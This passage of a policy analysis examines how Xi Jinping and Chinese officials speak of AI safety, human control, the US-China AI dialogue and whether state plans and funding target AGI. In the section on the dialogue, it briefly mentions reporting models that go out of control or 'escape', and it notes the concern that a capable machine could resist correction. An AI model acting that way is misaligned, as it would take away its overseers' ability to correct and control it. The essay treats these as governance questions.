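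Yang Qingfeng (2026) continues to write about superintelligence in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解*, where he answers colleagues who dismiss it as a new buzzword or a form of entertainment. In June 2026 his institute at Fudan issued *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (artificial superintelligence) for a forum at that year's World AI Conference. The experts named in the report include Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute. This doesn't commit either institution to the report's views, but it does mean that Fan, who works on China's technical standards, has lent his name to a report about superintelligence.

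## What Xi Jinping and Chinese diplomats have said

Xi's recorded remarks on AI are short, and most concern chips, data and industry. His warnings would fit on a page or two, and they don't address the theorists' question of whether a machine could become a subject. Their wording has changed since 2018. The phrase that AI must always remain under human control first appeared in an ethics code by a committee of experts, and by November 2026 Xi was using it in talks with the US president.

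### Warnings to officials at home

Four texts from the top of the Party show how the domestic language developed.

| Text | Words on danger | General or superhuman AI | Instructions to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo study session, October 2018 | "Potential risks"; AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) | Neither | Study and prevent the risks; research legal, ethical and social problems |
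| Politburo meeting on the economy, April 2023 | "Attach importance to preventing risks" | 通用人工智能, undefined | Promote it and build an ecosystem for innovation |
| Central Committee decision at the Third Plenum, July 2024 | "AI safety" | Neither | Set up a system of oversight |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" | Neither | Speed up laws and ethical standards; build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

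In 2018, at the Politburo's first study session on AI, Xi called the technology strategic and told officials to keep its core parts in Chinese hands. He listed "autonomous control" (自主操控), a machine's ability to operate by itself, among AI's new features, without suggesting that this might be a problem. He gave no examples of AI's risks.

The April 2023 meeting is the only one of the four occasions on which the leaders mentioned 通用人工智能, which can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI. They gave it one sentence in a long readout on the economy, right after one about charging points and power grids for electric cars. They were probably referring to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, and the industry China hoped to build in response, since they would probably have said more about a machine that could rival humans. The sentence uses the same verb, "attach importance to" (重视),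 for developing the technology and for preventing its risks, as the Party habitually pairs development with security. A month later the National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, called for better security governance of online data and AI, again without specifying the dangers.

The Third Plenum decision carries more weight because the whole Central Committee approved it. Its drafters put AI oversight in a paragraph on public safety, after workplace accidents, food, medicines and biosecurity. They dealt with generative AI (systems that produce text and images) elsewhere, in a passage on managing online opinion. This placement suggests that they saw AI as a possible cause of accidents as well as a source of forbidden speech. They did not say which accidents they had in mind, and these could include ordinary ones such as a fault in a self-driving car.

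Xi's remarks of April 2025 contain the longest warning of the four. His Chinese distinguishes opportunities China has "never had" (前所未有) from risks it has "never met" (前所未遇), but CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* translates both as "unprecedented". Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. In *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum with contributions from Graham Webster, Kristy Loke and others, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little the message had changed. She found no mention of language models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), AGI or superintelligence. The invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was known for his work in computer vision and pattern recognition, not in the branches of AI that were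 then booming.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, took a position between these two in the same forum. They wrote that the leadership had never before called AI's risks unprecedented, and that high-level documents usually give safety a sentence or two, while this one gave it a paragraph. But Xi did not name a technology or a scenario. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered the gravest risks of advanced AI. Their reading seems the soundest, because they credit Xi with a stronger warning without guessing what he was warning about. The emergency-response system he asked for would suit a large data leak as well as a machine that nobody could stop.

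Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, argued that Chinese policymakers tacitly support building AGI, provided that it is useful to the economy and has basic safety mechanisms. She may well be right, but she starts from Xi's call for a "paradigm shift", which is poor evidence for this. Xi was talking about using AI to change how scientists do research, and his sentence would make sense even if AI never improved after that spring.

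The April readout also uses "controllable" in two senses. When Xi asked for AI chips and software that are 自主可控, he meant that China should be able to make and run them without depending on foreigners. When he asked for AI itself to be 可控, he meant that it should stay within safe limits. A model trained entirely on Chinese chips could withstand an American export ban and still resist correction, so we could learn little about Xi's view of runaway machines by counting how often he says "controllable".

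Xi used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" and called for self-reliance at both the 2018 and 2025 study sessions, even though ChatGPT had risen to prominence in the six and a half years between them. In 2025 he added the word "unprecedented" and mechanisms for monitoring and emergencies, but did not mention general AI, which had appeared once in 2023. In November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on governing the internet, a much older concern of the Party's.

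### Where "human control" came from

The phrase about human control has a separate history, mostly in documents for specialists and foreigners. In September 2021 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued a set of ethical norms for AI that gave people the right to refuse an AI service and to leave an interaction or halt a system at any time. The same clause ended with the requirement to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). In that setting the phrase meant fairly specifically that a person could switch the system off.

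Xi brought the phrase into diplomacy in October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The text repeats the same sixteen characters, this time as a duty of developers, along with a duty to make their systems easier to explain and predict. The dangers it lists include misuse by terrorists and organised criminals and the use of AI to spread disinformation or meddle in other countries' affairs, but it doesn't mention superintelligence.

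Much of the initiative is about who makes the rules for AI. It opposes exclusive blocs and "technological monopolies" that keep other countries from developing AI, plainly a complaint about American chip restrictions, and it supports discussion of a new governing institution under the United Nations. Xi later promoted a body of this kind, the proposed World AI Cooperation Organisation. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that he first commented on it at the November 2025 summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, and said it could make AI a "public good for the international community".

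Singer sees the "public good" language as evidence that ideas from AI safety are reaching Xi. He traces it to a statement signed in Venice in 2024 by scientists from several countries who worry about losing control of AI. But Chinese diplomats were already calling vaccines a global public good in 2020, so it is at least as likely that the scientists chose a phrase Chinese officials already liked.

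In July 2026 Xi repeated the demand for human control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Like the Belt and Road forum, the conference draws an international audience.

### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

Chinese leaders made their most specific promise about human control in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. Because the understanding covers a single decision and clearly assigns it to humans, an outsider could in principle describe what would violate it.

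The understanding also required little of either government, since neither had announced a plan to give that decision to a machine. It covers the decision but not the information behind it. Suppose that early-warning software reports 40 incoming missiles and recommends a launch, and that the president has six minutes to respond. He makes the decision himself, as the understanding requires, but he can't check the report in the time he has. If the report is false and he orders a launch, he will have started a nuclear war even though a human controlled the decision. To prevent that, the two sides would have to discuss how their warning systems work, which both would be very reluctant to do.

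The risk of an ordinary software fault is reason enough to want this understanding, even for someone who doesn't believe in superintelligence. Xi's agreement therefore shows that he thinks some decisions are too important to leave to machines, but it doesn't show that he expects machines to seek power.

### Two names for one dialogue

American and Chinese delegations held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no agreement. The talks resumed at a much higher level in New York in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's lead official on trade. Taiwan's *United Daily News*, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), describes the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although the Geneva talks came earlier. The New York discussions took place alongside trade consultations, and Xinhua filed its report, *Chinese, US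 teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), under business news.

The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) quotes Bessent telling reporters on 21 September that the new mechanism was "going to be called the U.S.-China AI Dialogue". The next day President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that official American documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and invited other countries to do the same. Xi arrived in Washington that week for a state visit. By the time he left, the two governments had published different names for the dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from the American fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *美國將「人工智能」改稱「超級智能」*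 (2026), from the Hong Kong news service ET Net, reproduces the Chinese text.

| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue (中美人工智能对话) |
| Subject | Risks and benefits "related to SI" | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Emergencies | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents |
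| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Nothing |

The texts match closely except on the name and whether the leaders had agreed to one. Trump wrote online that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* noted that Beijing had not confirmed this.

A reporter asked the foreign ministry about the American use of "superintelligence" on 26 September, and the state broadcaster published the answer as *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). A spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the American side's wording" (尊重美方的提法), adding that the technology was still developing and that all parties could talk further and seek consensus. The word translated as "wording", *tifa*, is the Party's term for a set phrase. It is also an everyday word, so the choice may mean nothing, but the spokesperson attributed the phrase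 to the Americans and kept saying "artificial intelligence" throughout the answer. Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* carried the same message in English.

Beijing refused Trump's new name for AI, not the idea of superintelligence. Trump wants the new name because "artificial means it's fake", as he told reporters in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In his usage, even an airline's chatbot counts as super intelligence, so adopting the term would have humoured an American president without conceding anything about machines that outperform humans. Chinese officials also had an ordinary reason to refuse. Their laws, plans and speeches all use 人工智能, and officials in a system that treats paraphrase as an error do not readily change a basic term at a foreigner's request.

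Xi's remarks at the White House are more informative than the quarrel over names. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries should jointly prevent people from misusing AI or using it maliciously. In the next sentence he called for keeping "human control over AI technology" (人类对人工智能技术的管控). By control he may have meant more than preventing misuse, since he had just mentioned that, but repetition is common in Party prose. He had spoken in similar terms at the welcoming ceremony, where he listed AI first among the subjects for discussion. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the remarks reflected growing concern within China about whether either government could contain the technology. This is weak evidence, because the official was anonymous and was describing another government's thinking.

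Trump had said before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Two days later he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". This gave Xi an easy chance to look like the more responsible of the two. Yet Xinhua attributed the gravest line in its report, that AI "concerns the future of humanity" (关乎人类未来), to Trump.

The fullest Chinese description of what the dialogue might do came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. After speaking to someone involved on the Chinese side, it said the two governments would need to settle in November which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control (严重失控). They would also need to decide which events to report, such as models going out of control or "escaping" (逃逸), how quickly to report them, what information to include,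 and what happens to a government that fails to report. This language is much closer to safety researchers' concerns than anything in Xi's remarks, and a state broadcaster is unlikely to have published it against the negotiators' wishes. However, the piece has far less authority than an official readout, and it describes topics for discussion rather than anything the two sides have agreed.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

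Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) words the last clause in the same sixteen characters as the 2021 ethics norms and the 2023 initiative. The remark comes at the end of a paragraph about Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migrants and telephone fraud. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) has an English version.

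Xinhua also reported that Trump wanted more cooperation in "agricultural products, energy, superintelligence and other fields" (农产品、能源、超级智能等领域). In September the agency had reported him as saying "artificial intelligence", although he was already insisting on "superintelligence". By November its editors had evidently decided to translate him literally, which fits the foreign ministry's promise to respect American wording. 超级智能 has therefore appeared in a Xinhua report of a meeting between heads of state, but as a courtesy to Trump. Someone searching Chinese media for the term could easily mistake this for a breakthrough.

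The American record is less precise. Soon after the meeting, the White House had not yet released a readout, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a report from the aggregator HeadTopics. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have at least minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026). On the same day, he promised the APEC leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

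Bessent made a larger claim on CNBC the next day. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that the presidents agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. If accurate, this goes well beyond Lima, because it would cover drone strikes and blockades as well as nuclear launches. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, found nothing about limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. China had agreed to the narrower 2024 promise in writing. Its silence on the broader one suggests that Xi made a general remark about human control and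 Bessent applied it to the armed forces, though Bessent may have heard something that Beijing preferred not to publish.

Even in Bessent's version, the rule would need much more detail before anyone could follow it. One question in the Czech report is whether an officer could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents, and having a human check every step slows those decisions. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

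The Shenzhen meeting did not slow the technological rivalry. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through data centres abroad. But the two presidents agreed to write an action plan for stable relations. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that they expected to meet again in Miami in December.

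The detailed talks on AI were to follow separately, and United Daily News gave 27 November as the agreed date. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Three days before the agreed date, Gilad Abiri urged the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system, in a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

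### Doctrine or a convenient phrase

Human control of AI is arguably now doctrine. Xi has used the phrase with an American president twice in two months, and his November wording matched the older documents character for character. Ministry drafters must check new rules against his speeches, so they now have good reason to include it. Like Wen Ping's plea to keep AI a tool, the phrase also implies that control could lapse, since there would be little reason to insist on it otherwise.

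The opposing argument is that the phrase leaves too much out. Xi did not specify which humans should have control. If a company can steer its model but censors cannot prevent some of the model's political answers, the model is under human control but not the Party's. A surveillance system that does what the police want also meets the requirement, whatever it does to the people it watches. Xi also did not say what to do when control weakens. The 2021 norms gave people the right to halt the system, but that detail was missing when the phrase was used in Shenzhen.

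Xi made his statements about human control to a forum of foreign governments, an international conference and an American president, and none of the four domestic texts in the first table contains the phrase. Howard Wang of RAND treated the formula about development and security as settled only once it had appeared in collective documents and newspapers across the country. By that standard, "safe, reliable and controllable" is a stronger candidate for the Party's line than human control. It is also even vaguer, because it doesn't mention humans.

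The second reading fits the record better for now. Xi has taken a firm diplomatic position that AI should not escape human control, which puts this part of the idea at the third degree of uptake, use by top leaders. He has not adopted the argument behind it, that a capable machine could have the wrong goals and resist correction. As far as outsiders can see, Beijing has so far given up nothing to hold this position.

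That could change through the incident channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash, and who would be on each end of the line. To answer him, Chinese officials would have to define in writing what counts as a model being out of control. If a Chinese company's model met that definition, the company would have to tell Beijing, and Beijing would have to tell Washington.

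## What the state's plans fund and whether they aim at general intelligence

Beijing's economic plans guide spending, unlike its promises about human control, because ministries, provinces and state banks use the plans to decide what to pay for. The three that matter most for AI are the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, AI Plus of August 2025 and the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. None of them sets a date for a machine as capable as a person, and foreign specialists disagree about whether the planners want one at all.

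### Growing with fewer workers

*15th Five Year Plan Draft NON FINAL* (NPC Observer, 2026) includes a table of 20 national indicators that helps to explain the appeal of AI. China's GDP grew by 5 per cent in 2025 and output per worker by 6.1 per cent. Output per worker can grow faster than total output only if the number of workers falls, in this case by about 1 per cent. The planners want productivity to keep growing faster than GDP until 2030, so they evidently expect the workforce to go on shrinking.

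The leadership hopes that AI will fill the gap. Rebecca Arcesati's MERICS commentary, *China's next five-year bet on AI*, describes a "techno-solutionist" outlook in which AI addresses an ageing population, weak consumption and climate change. Xi also wants to use AI to upgrade mines, chemical plants and other old industries while new ones develop alongside them. The long-term goal is "national rejuvenation", the Party's phrase for restoring China to wealth and power. As a step towards it, the planners want GDP per person to match that of a moderately developed country by 2035.

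The state's plans focus most on self-reliance. The draft calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not on that list but appears in the next passage, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, as a field where China should speed up work on basic theory.

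### Targets for output and adoption

The State Council issued the 2017 plan on 20 July, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive* lists the plan's three phases. The plan calls for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its target for the core AI industry's output rises from 150 billion yuan in the first phase to 400 billion in the second and more than 1 trillion in the third.

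According to the summary in DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy*, one of the plan's principles was to use the socialist system to concentrate resources on major AI projects. But ChinaTalk put spending on the state's "AI megaproject" in those years at only $300 million, shared among dozens of small research projects.

AI Plus aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and to be everywhere by 2035. Arcesati reads these figures as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts, since nobody could enforce them. Officials seem to have responded. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) promises a penetration rate above 90 per cent by 2030 and a local "intelligent economy" worth more than 250 billion yuan.

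An official can meet an adoption target without any progress towards general intelligence. If 700 of every 1,000 phones in a city have an AI assistant and owners replace 200 of the others with phones that have one, the adoption rate rises from 70 to 90 per cent, even if the assistant is no better than last year's.

The State Council's AI Plus document also makes a claim from historical materialism, that AI will drive a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces and bring deep changes to the relations of production. This goes further than calling AI a useful tool. But the changes that the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* quotes from the document are modest by comparison, and none concerns who owns the machines. They include "AI-native enterprises", AI agents that firms can rent as a service, and "human–machine symbiosis" in public administration.

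Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University, has reportedly said that AI Plus never mentions AGI. The Jamestown article, which makes the strongest case that Beijing wants AGI, indirectly supports him. The passages it quotes from AI Plus are about agents and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), which it calls only "AGI-adjacent".

### The Five-Year Plan's verbs

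The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) in half a sentence about AI models. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence* reports that the draft mentions AI more than 50 times. The plan's verbs are more informative than this count, because Chinese planners choose them carefully and local officials read them as signals of how urgent each task is.

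| Subject | What the planners undertake to do |
|---|---|
| Chips, machine tools, basic software and other weak points | Take "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs |
| AI in industry | "Seize the commanding heights" of application |
| General-purpose and industry-specific models | "Promote" both together |
| Very large computing clusters | "Study the case for" (论证) building them |
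| 通用人工智能 | "Explore" paths for its development |
| Brain-inspired general intelligence systems | "Build" them |

The top and bottom rows come from the draft, and the others are also in the adopted text that Xinhua published. The verb in the bottom row, "build", is much firmer than "explore", but the row comes from a box of research tasks, nearly all of which have firm verbs. In that box, it follows work on the treatment of brain diseases. The planners also left general intelligence out of their list of future sources of growth, which includes nuclear fusion, brain–computer interfaces and robots.

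The chapters on AI never mention superintelligence. They call for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which Xi asked for in April 2025. The abuses they name are misuse of data, deepfakes and leaks of private information. They present general intelligence only as something China might develop, not as a danger.

### Six characters, two translations

Much of the foreign debate depends on how 通用人工智能 is translated. 通用 means "in general use" or "general-purpose", as in a part that fits many machines, and 人工智能 is "artificial intelligence".

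| Plan | Chinese | Wording that suggests AGI | Wording that suggests general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" (Jamestown) | data-driven mathematical models and theory for general-purpose AI |
| 2026 | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" (Xinhua) | explore ways to develop general-purpose AI |

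The 2017 phrase is a weak basis for claiming a long-standing AGI goal. It is about mathematics, and 通用 could grammatically describe the models, making them "general mathematical models for AI". The Jamestown Foundation article supports its reading with another phrase from the plan, about AI with "strong generalization capabilities". But generalization (泛化) is an ordinary machine learning term for how well a system handles examples outside its training data, which matters even for a spam filter. The article later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term 通用人工智能, although it has already quoted the term from the 2017 plan.

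In the following years, official sources mostly used 通用人工智能 in its everyday sense. After the Politburo mentioned the term in April 2023, an opinion piece in *People's Daily* referred to the meeting and contrasted the term with specialised AI. According to ChinaTalk, the article was about systems that can do several kinds of task, not machines that out-think people. A survey of the "通用人工智能 industry" by CCID (2025), a research institute under the industry ministry, measures the industry's size by sales of large language models, so it applies the term to technology that already exists. The survey also cites a forecast of 79.8 per cent growth a year.

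The 2026 clause is harder to explain in this way. The plan's next sentence calls for developing and using general-purpose large models (通用大模型) alongside industry-specific ones. Those models already exist. If 通用人工智能 meant the same thing, the planners would have had little reason to call for exploring paths towards it one sentence earlier. They more likely mean something beyond today's models.

Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) also uses "artificial general intelligence" in English. This wording carries some weight because the agency speaks for the state, but its translators may simply have used the standard dictionary equivalent. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That is true only if the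 2017 phrase meant something other than AGI.

The best translation therefore seems to be "general-purpose AI" in 2017 and "AGI", in a loose sense, in 2026. The qualifier is needed because Chinese writers have not agreed on a definition. The philosopher Liu Yongmou finds that different fields use the term so differently that technical debate about it is stuck in a "nominalist dilemma", an argument over a name.

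If the term means general-purpose AI, the state has promised to support better versions of products that companies already sell. If it means AGI, the state has included a machine with human-level abilities in its plans for the first time, though only as something to explore. Superintelligence is not a goal under either translation, because a machine could match people across most tasks without far surpassing them.

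### The case that China is not racing

Kristy Loke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on the risks of advanced AI, argued in The Wire China in the second half of 2025 that the race to AGI is between American companies. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers see current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They added that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that nothing in the country resembled the Manhattan Project.

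They wrote before the Five-Year Plan appeared, and its clause on AGI weakens one of their claims. But the clause calls only for exploring AGI, and a government normally does more than that with a priority. Trivium China reads the verb "explore" as a hedge, either because Beijing doubts that ever larger models are the only route to more general AI or because it does not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also finds that the plan prioritizes spreading AI through the economy.

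Some Chinese computer scientists would like the state to stay cautious. *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?* (2026), an article in a Chinese computing journal, answers no. It recommends "trustworthy and usable AI" and "bounded intelligence" as the main aims, but also allows for general models running in data centres alongside specialised ones.

In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic, and judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case. In 2023 the company Baidu had to wait months for a licence before it could open its chatbot to the public, and a government in a hurry would be unlikely to impose such a delay. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of the Party's science commission, said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy,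 which it may well be. The licensing delay is better evidence because it held back a Chinese company.

The best evidence for the Believer's view comes from Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi on AI. In *People's Daily* in February 2025, he wrote that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong" and called it a strategic commanding height in competition between great powers. The article was signed, so it expressed his own view.

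### The case that AGI is central

The Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that AGI had become one of the Party's top technological priorities. In its account, frontier research and wide adoption support each other. Research gives China control of the most advanced systems, and adoption produces income and political support. By this reasoning, AI Plus's push for adoption doesn't prove that Beijing is indifferent to AGI.

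That part of the argument is sound. Adoption can pay for research, and a company that sells a million subscriptions can buy more chips for its next model. But this shows only that adoption is compatible with a drive for AGI, and adoption is equally compatible with wanting better factories. To show that the Party is pursuing AGI, the article often treats large general-purpose models as if they were AGI. In June 2025, for example, the industry ministry told its units to coordinate the development of general and industry-specific large models, and the article concludes that AGI had been "written into the operating system" of industrial strategy. It also treats the ambitions of Alibaba's chief executive, who has said that AGI is certain to arrive, as a sign of what the Party-state believes.

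The local evidence is mixed. In 2023 Inner Mongolia held a contest for applications of "general artificial intelligence" that drew more than 120 companies, and Anhui held one with over 300 project teams, where winners could receive provincial subsidies if they moved to Anhui. Human-level AI did not yet exist, so the organisers must have meant general-purpose AI. Shanghai's programme of April 2025 was closer to research. It named five branches of general AI, including embodied AI (AI that acts through a robot or other physical body) and brain-inspired AI.

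Beijing's municipal measures of May 2023 use the term in both ways. City officials promised to pool computing power, open training data and apply general AI to medicine, finance and driverless cars. They also promised to explore "new paths" to general AI (探索通用人工智能新路径) through embodied and brain-inspired systems. The national plan three years later uses nearly the same wording. The phrase is short and fairly ordinary, so national planners may have arrived at it independently, but central officials often adopt language that a leading city has already tried.

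### An institute in Beijing and a programme in Wuhan

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the clearest example of the state funding AGI in the demanding sense. Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher, founded it in 2020 after returning from the University of California, Los Angeles. The city government and the ministries of science and education support it, and it works with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of a human, which under any translation means more than a better chatbot.

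According to the institute's brochure, Zhu set up special classes in general AI at both universities in 2021, and in 2023 the institute and Peking University opened a national key laboratory under his direction. In 2024 the institute unveiled Tong Tong (通通), an AI agent in the form of a little girl, which it calls the world's first general intelligent agent. The city government mentioned Tong Tong in its work report that year. This official praise shows that the project has political support, but not that Tong Tong is generally intelligent.

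Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, describe a programme in Wuhan to use embodied AI in factories, commerce and the supervision of residents, based on the idea that systems will become more general as they learn from the real world. If they are right, adoption is itself a route to AGI, and the usual contrast between the two largely disappears.

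It is unclear whether this route will lead to AGI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that AI research has a long record of approaches that were supposed to produce AGI and failed. Officials may also support an alternative route because it suits a country short of advanced chips, not because they expect it to succeed. Still, BIGAI and Wuhan together are enough to refute the claim that the Chinese state has no interest in AGI. They don't show that China has a national crash programme, since a large state can fund several approaches that are unlikely to succeed without committing heavily to any of them.

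### Where the money goes

The known sums favour chips and the AI industry in general.

| Programme | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The state's "AI megaproject" | $300 million | Dozens of small research projects |
| Bank of China programme, January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | The whole AI industry, including chips, data, algorithms and robotics |
| Third round of the state chip fund | $47 billion | Semiconductor manufacturing |
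| Further chip subsidies under consideration | Up to 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion) | Semiconductor companies |
| Safety technology in the 15th Five-Year Plan | No sum | One clause, shared with data governance |

The first three figures come from ChinaTalk, and Arcesati takes the fourth from Bloomberg. They cover different periods and forms of finance, so their sum would be meaningless. Much of the Bank of China's trillion yuan consists of loans, bonds, insurance and leasing, which borrowers must repay or customers must buy. Even so, the chip fund's third round alone is more than 150 times the size of the megaproject.

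None of the sums is for general intelligence alone. The closest was a funding call in which the industry ministry listed AGI as a focus area along with humanoid robots, brain–computer interfaces and the metaverse. The ministry asked for data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, about 1 per cent of the size of the 100,000-chip clusters American companies were building at the time.

Alibaba, a private company, made the largest investment of any Chinese organization that openly names AGI as its goal. In early 2025 it committed 380 billion yuan over three years to cloud and AI hardware, more than its capital spending of the previous decade. Alibaba also rents computing power to other businesses, so it would have had good commercial reasons to build much of this even without the goal of AGI.

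The last row of the table is weak evidence that Beijing does not care about AI safety. The plan attaches no sum to AI research either, and safety work costs much less than chip factories. A regulator can order every company to test its models without spending much public money, because the companies bear the cost.

### Belief, chips and budgets

The $47 billion chip fund is almost no evidence of whether China's leaders expect AGI. Faced with American limits on the sale of advanced chips, a finance minister who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2030 would pay for chip factories because AGI needs chips. A minister who thinks AGI is a fantasy could set an identical budget, because cars, phones and missiles need chips too.

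Small AI budgets are just as hard to interpret. The Believer in ChinaTalk argues that China has no giant clusters because export controls keep the best chips out. The Skeptic replies that China added more than 1 million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for ten clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small sites and left many idle. Ten is an upper limit, because the chips differ in quality and design and belong to many owners. But the new national system is meant to override such divided ownership, and the leadership had not used it to pool the chips. This is evidence that the leadership did not consider building giant clusters urgent, at least up to early 2025.

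The controls have also changed what the planners ask for. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that the Five-Year Plan aims to get more work out of the hardware China already has, partly through a national network that pools computing power and sends jobs to where there is capacity. This arrangement is better suited to thousands of hospitals and factories running their own applications than to training one enormous model, which requires chips close together with very fast connections between them.

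Washington's later decision to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers was a partial test of whether Beijing was racing to AGI. A government in such a race might have bought all it could get. Arcesati reports that Xi showed little enthusiasm, and that Beijing was moving towards a mix of chips, using foreign ones for the more advanced tasks while Huawei and other Chinese suppliers caught up. She concludes that self-reliance still comes first. This is good evidence that Beijing will give up some speed for independence. It doesn't rule out a desire for AGI, because a government that wanted AGI but expected a long contest would also avoid relying on chips its rival could cut off.

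A large AGI programme might be hidden in secret military research or in the withheld five-year plan for science and innovation. Very large computing clusters are harder to hide, since they need land, power stations and a great many chips. The planners have so far agreed only to study whether to build them. An order to build them, with chips taken from provinces that wanted them for their own AI Plus projects, would be much stronger evidence that the state believes in AGI than another clause about exploring paths to it.

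## How loss of control entered China's safety rules

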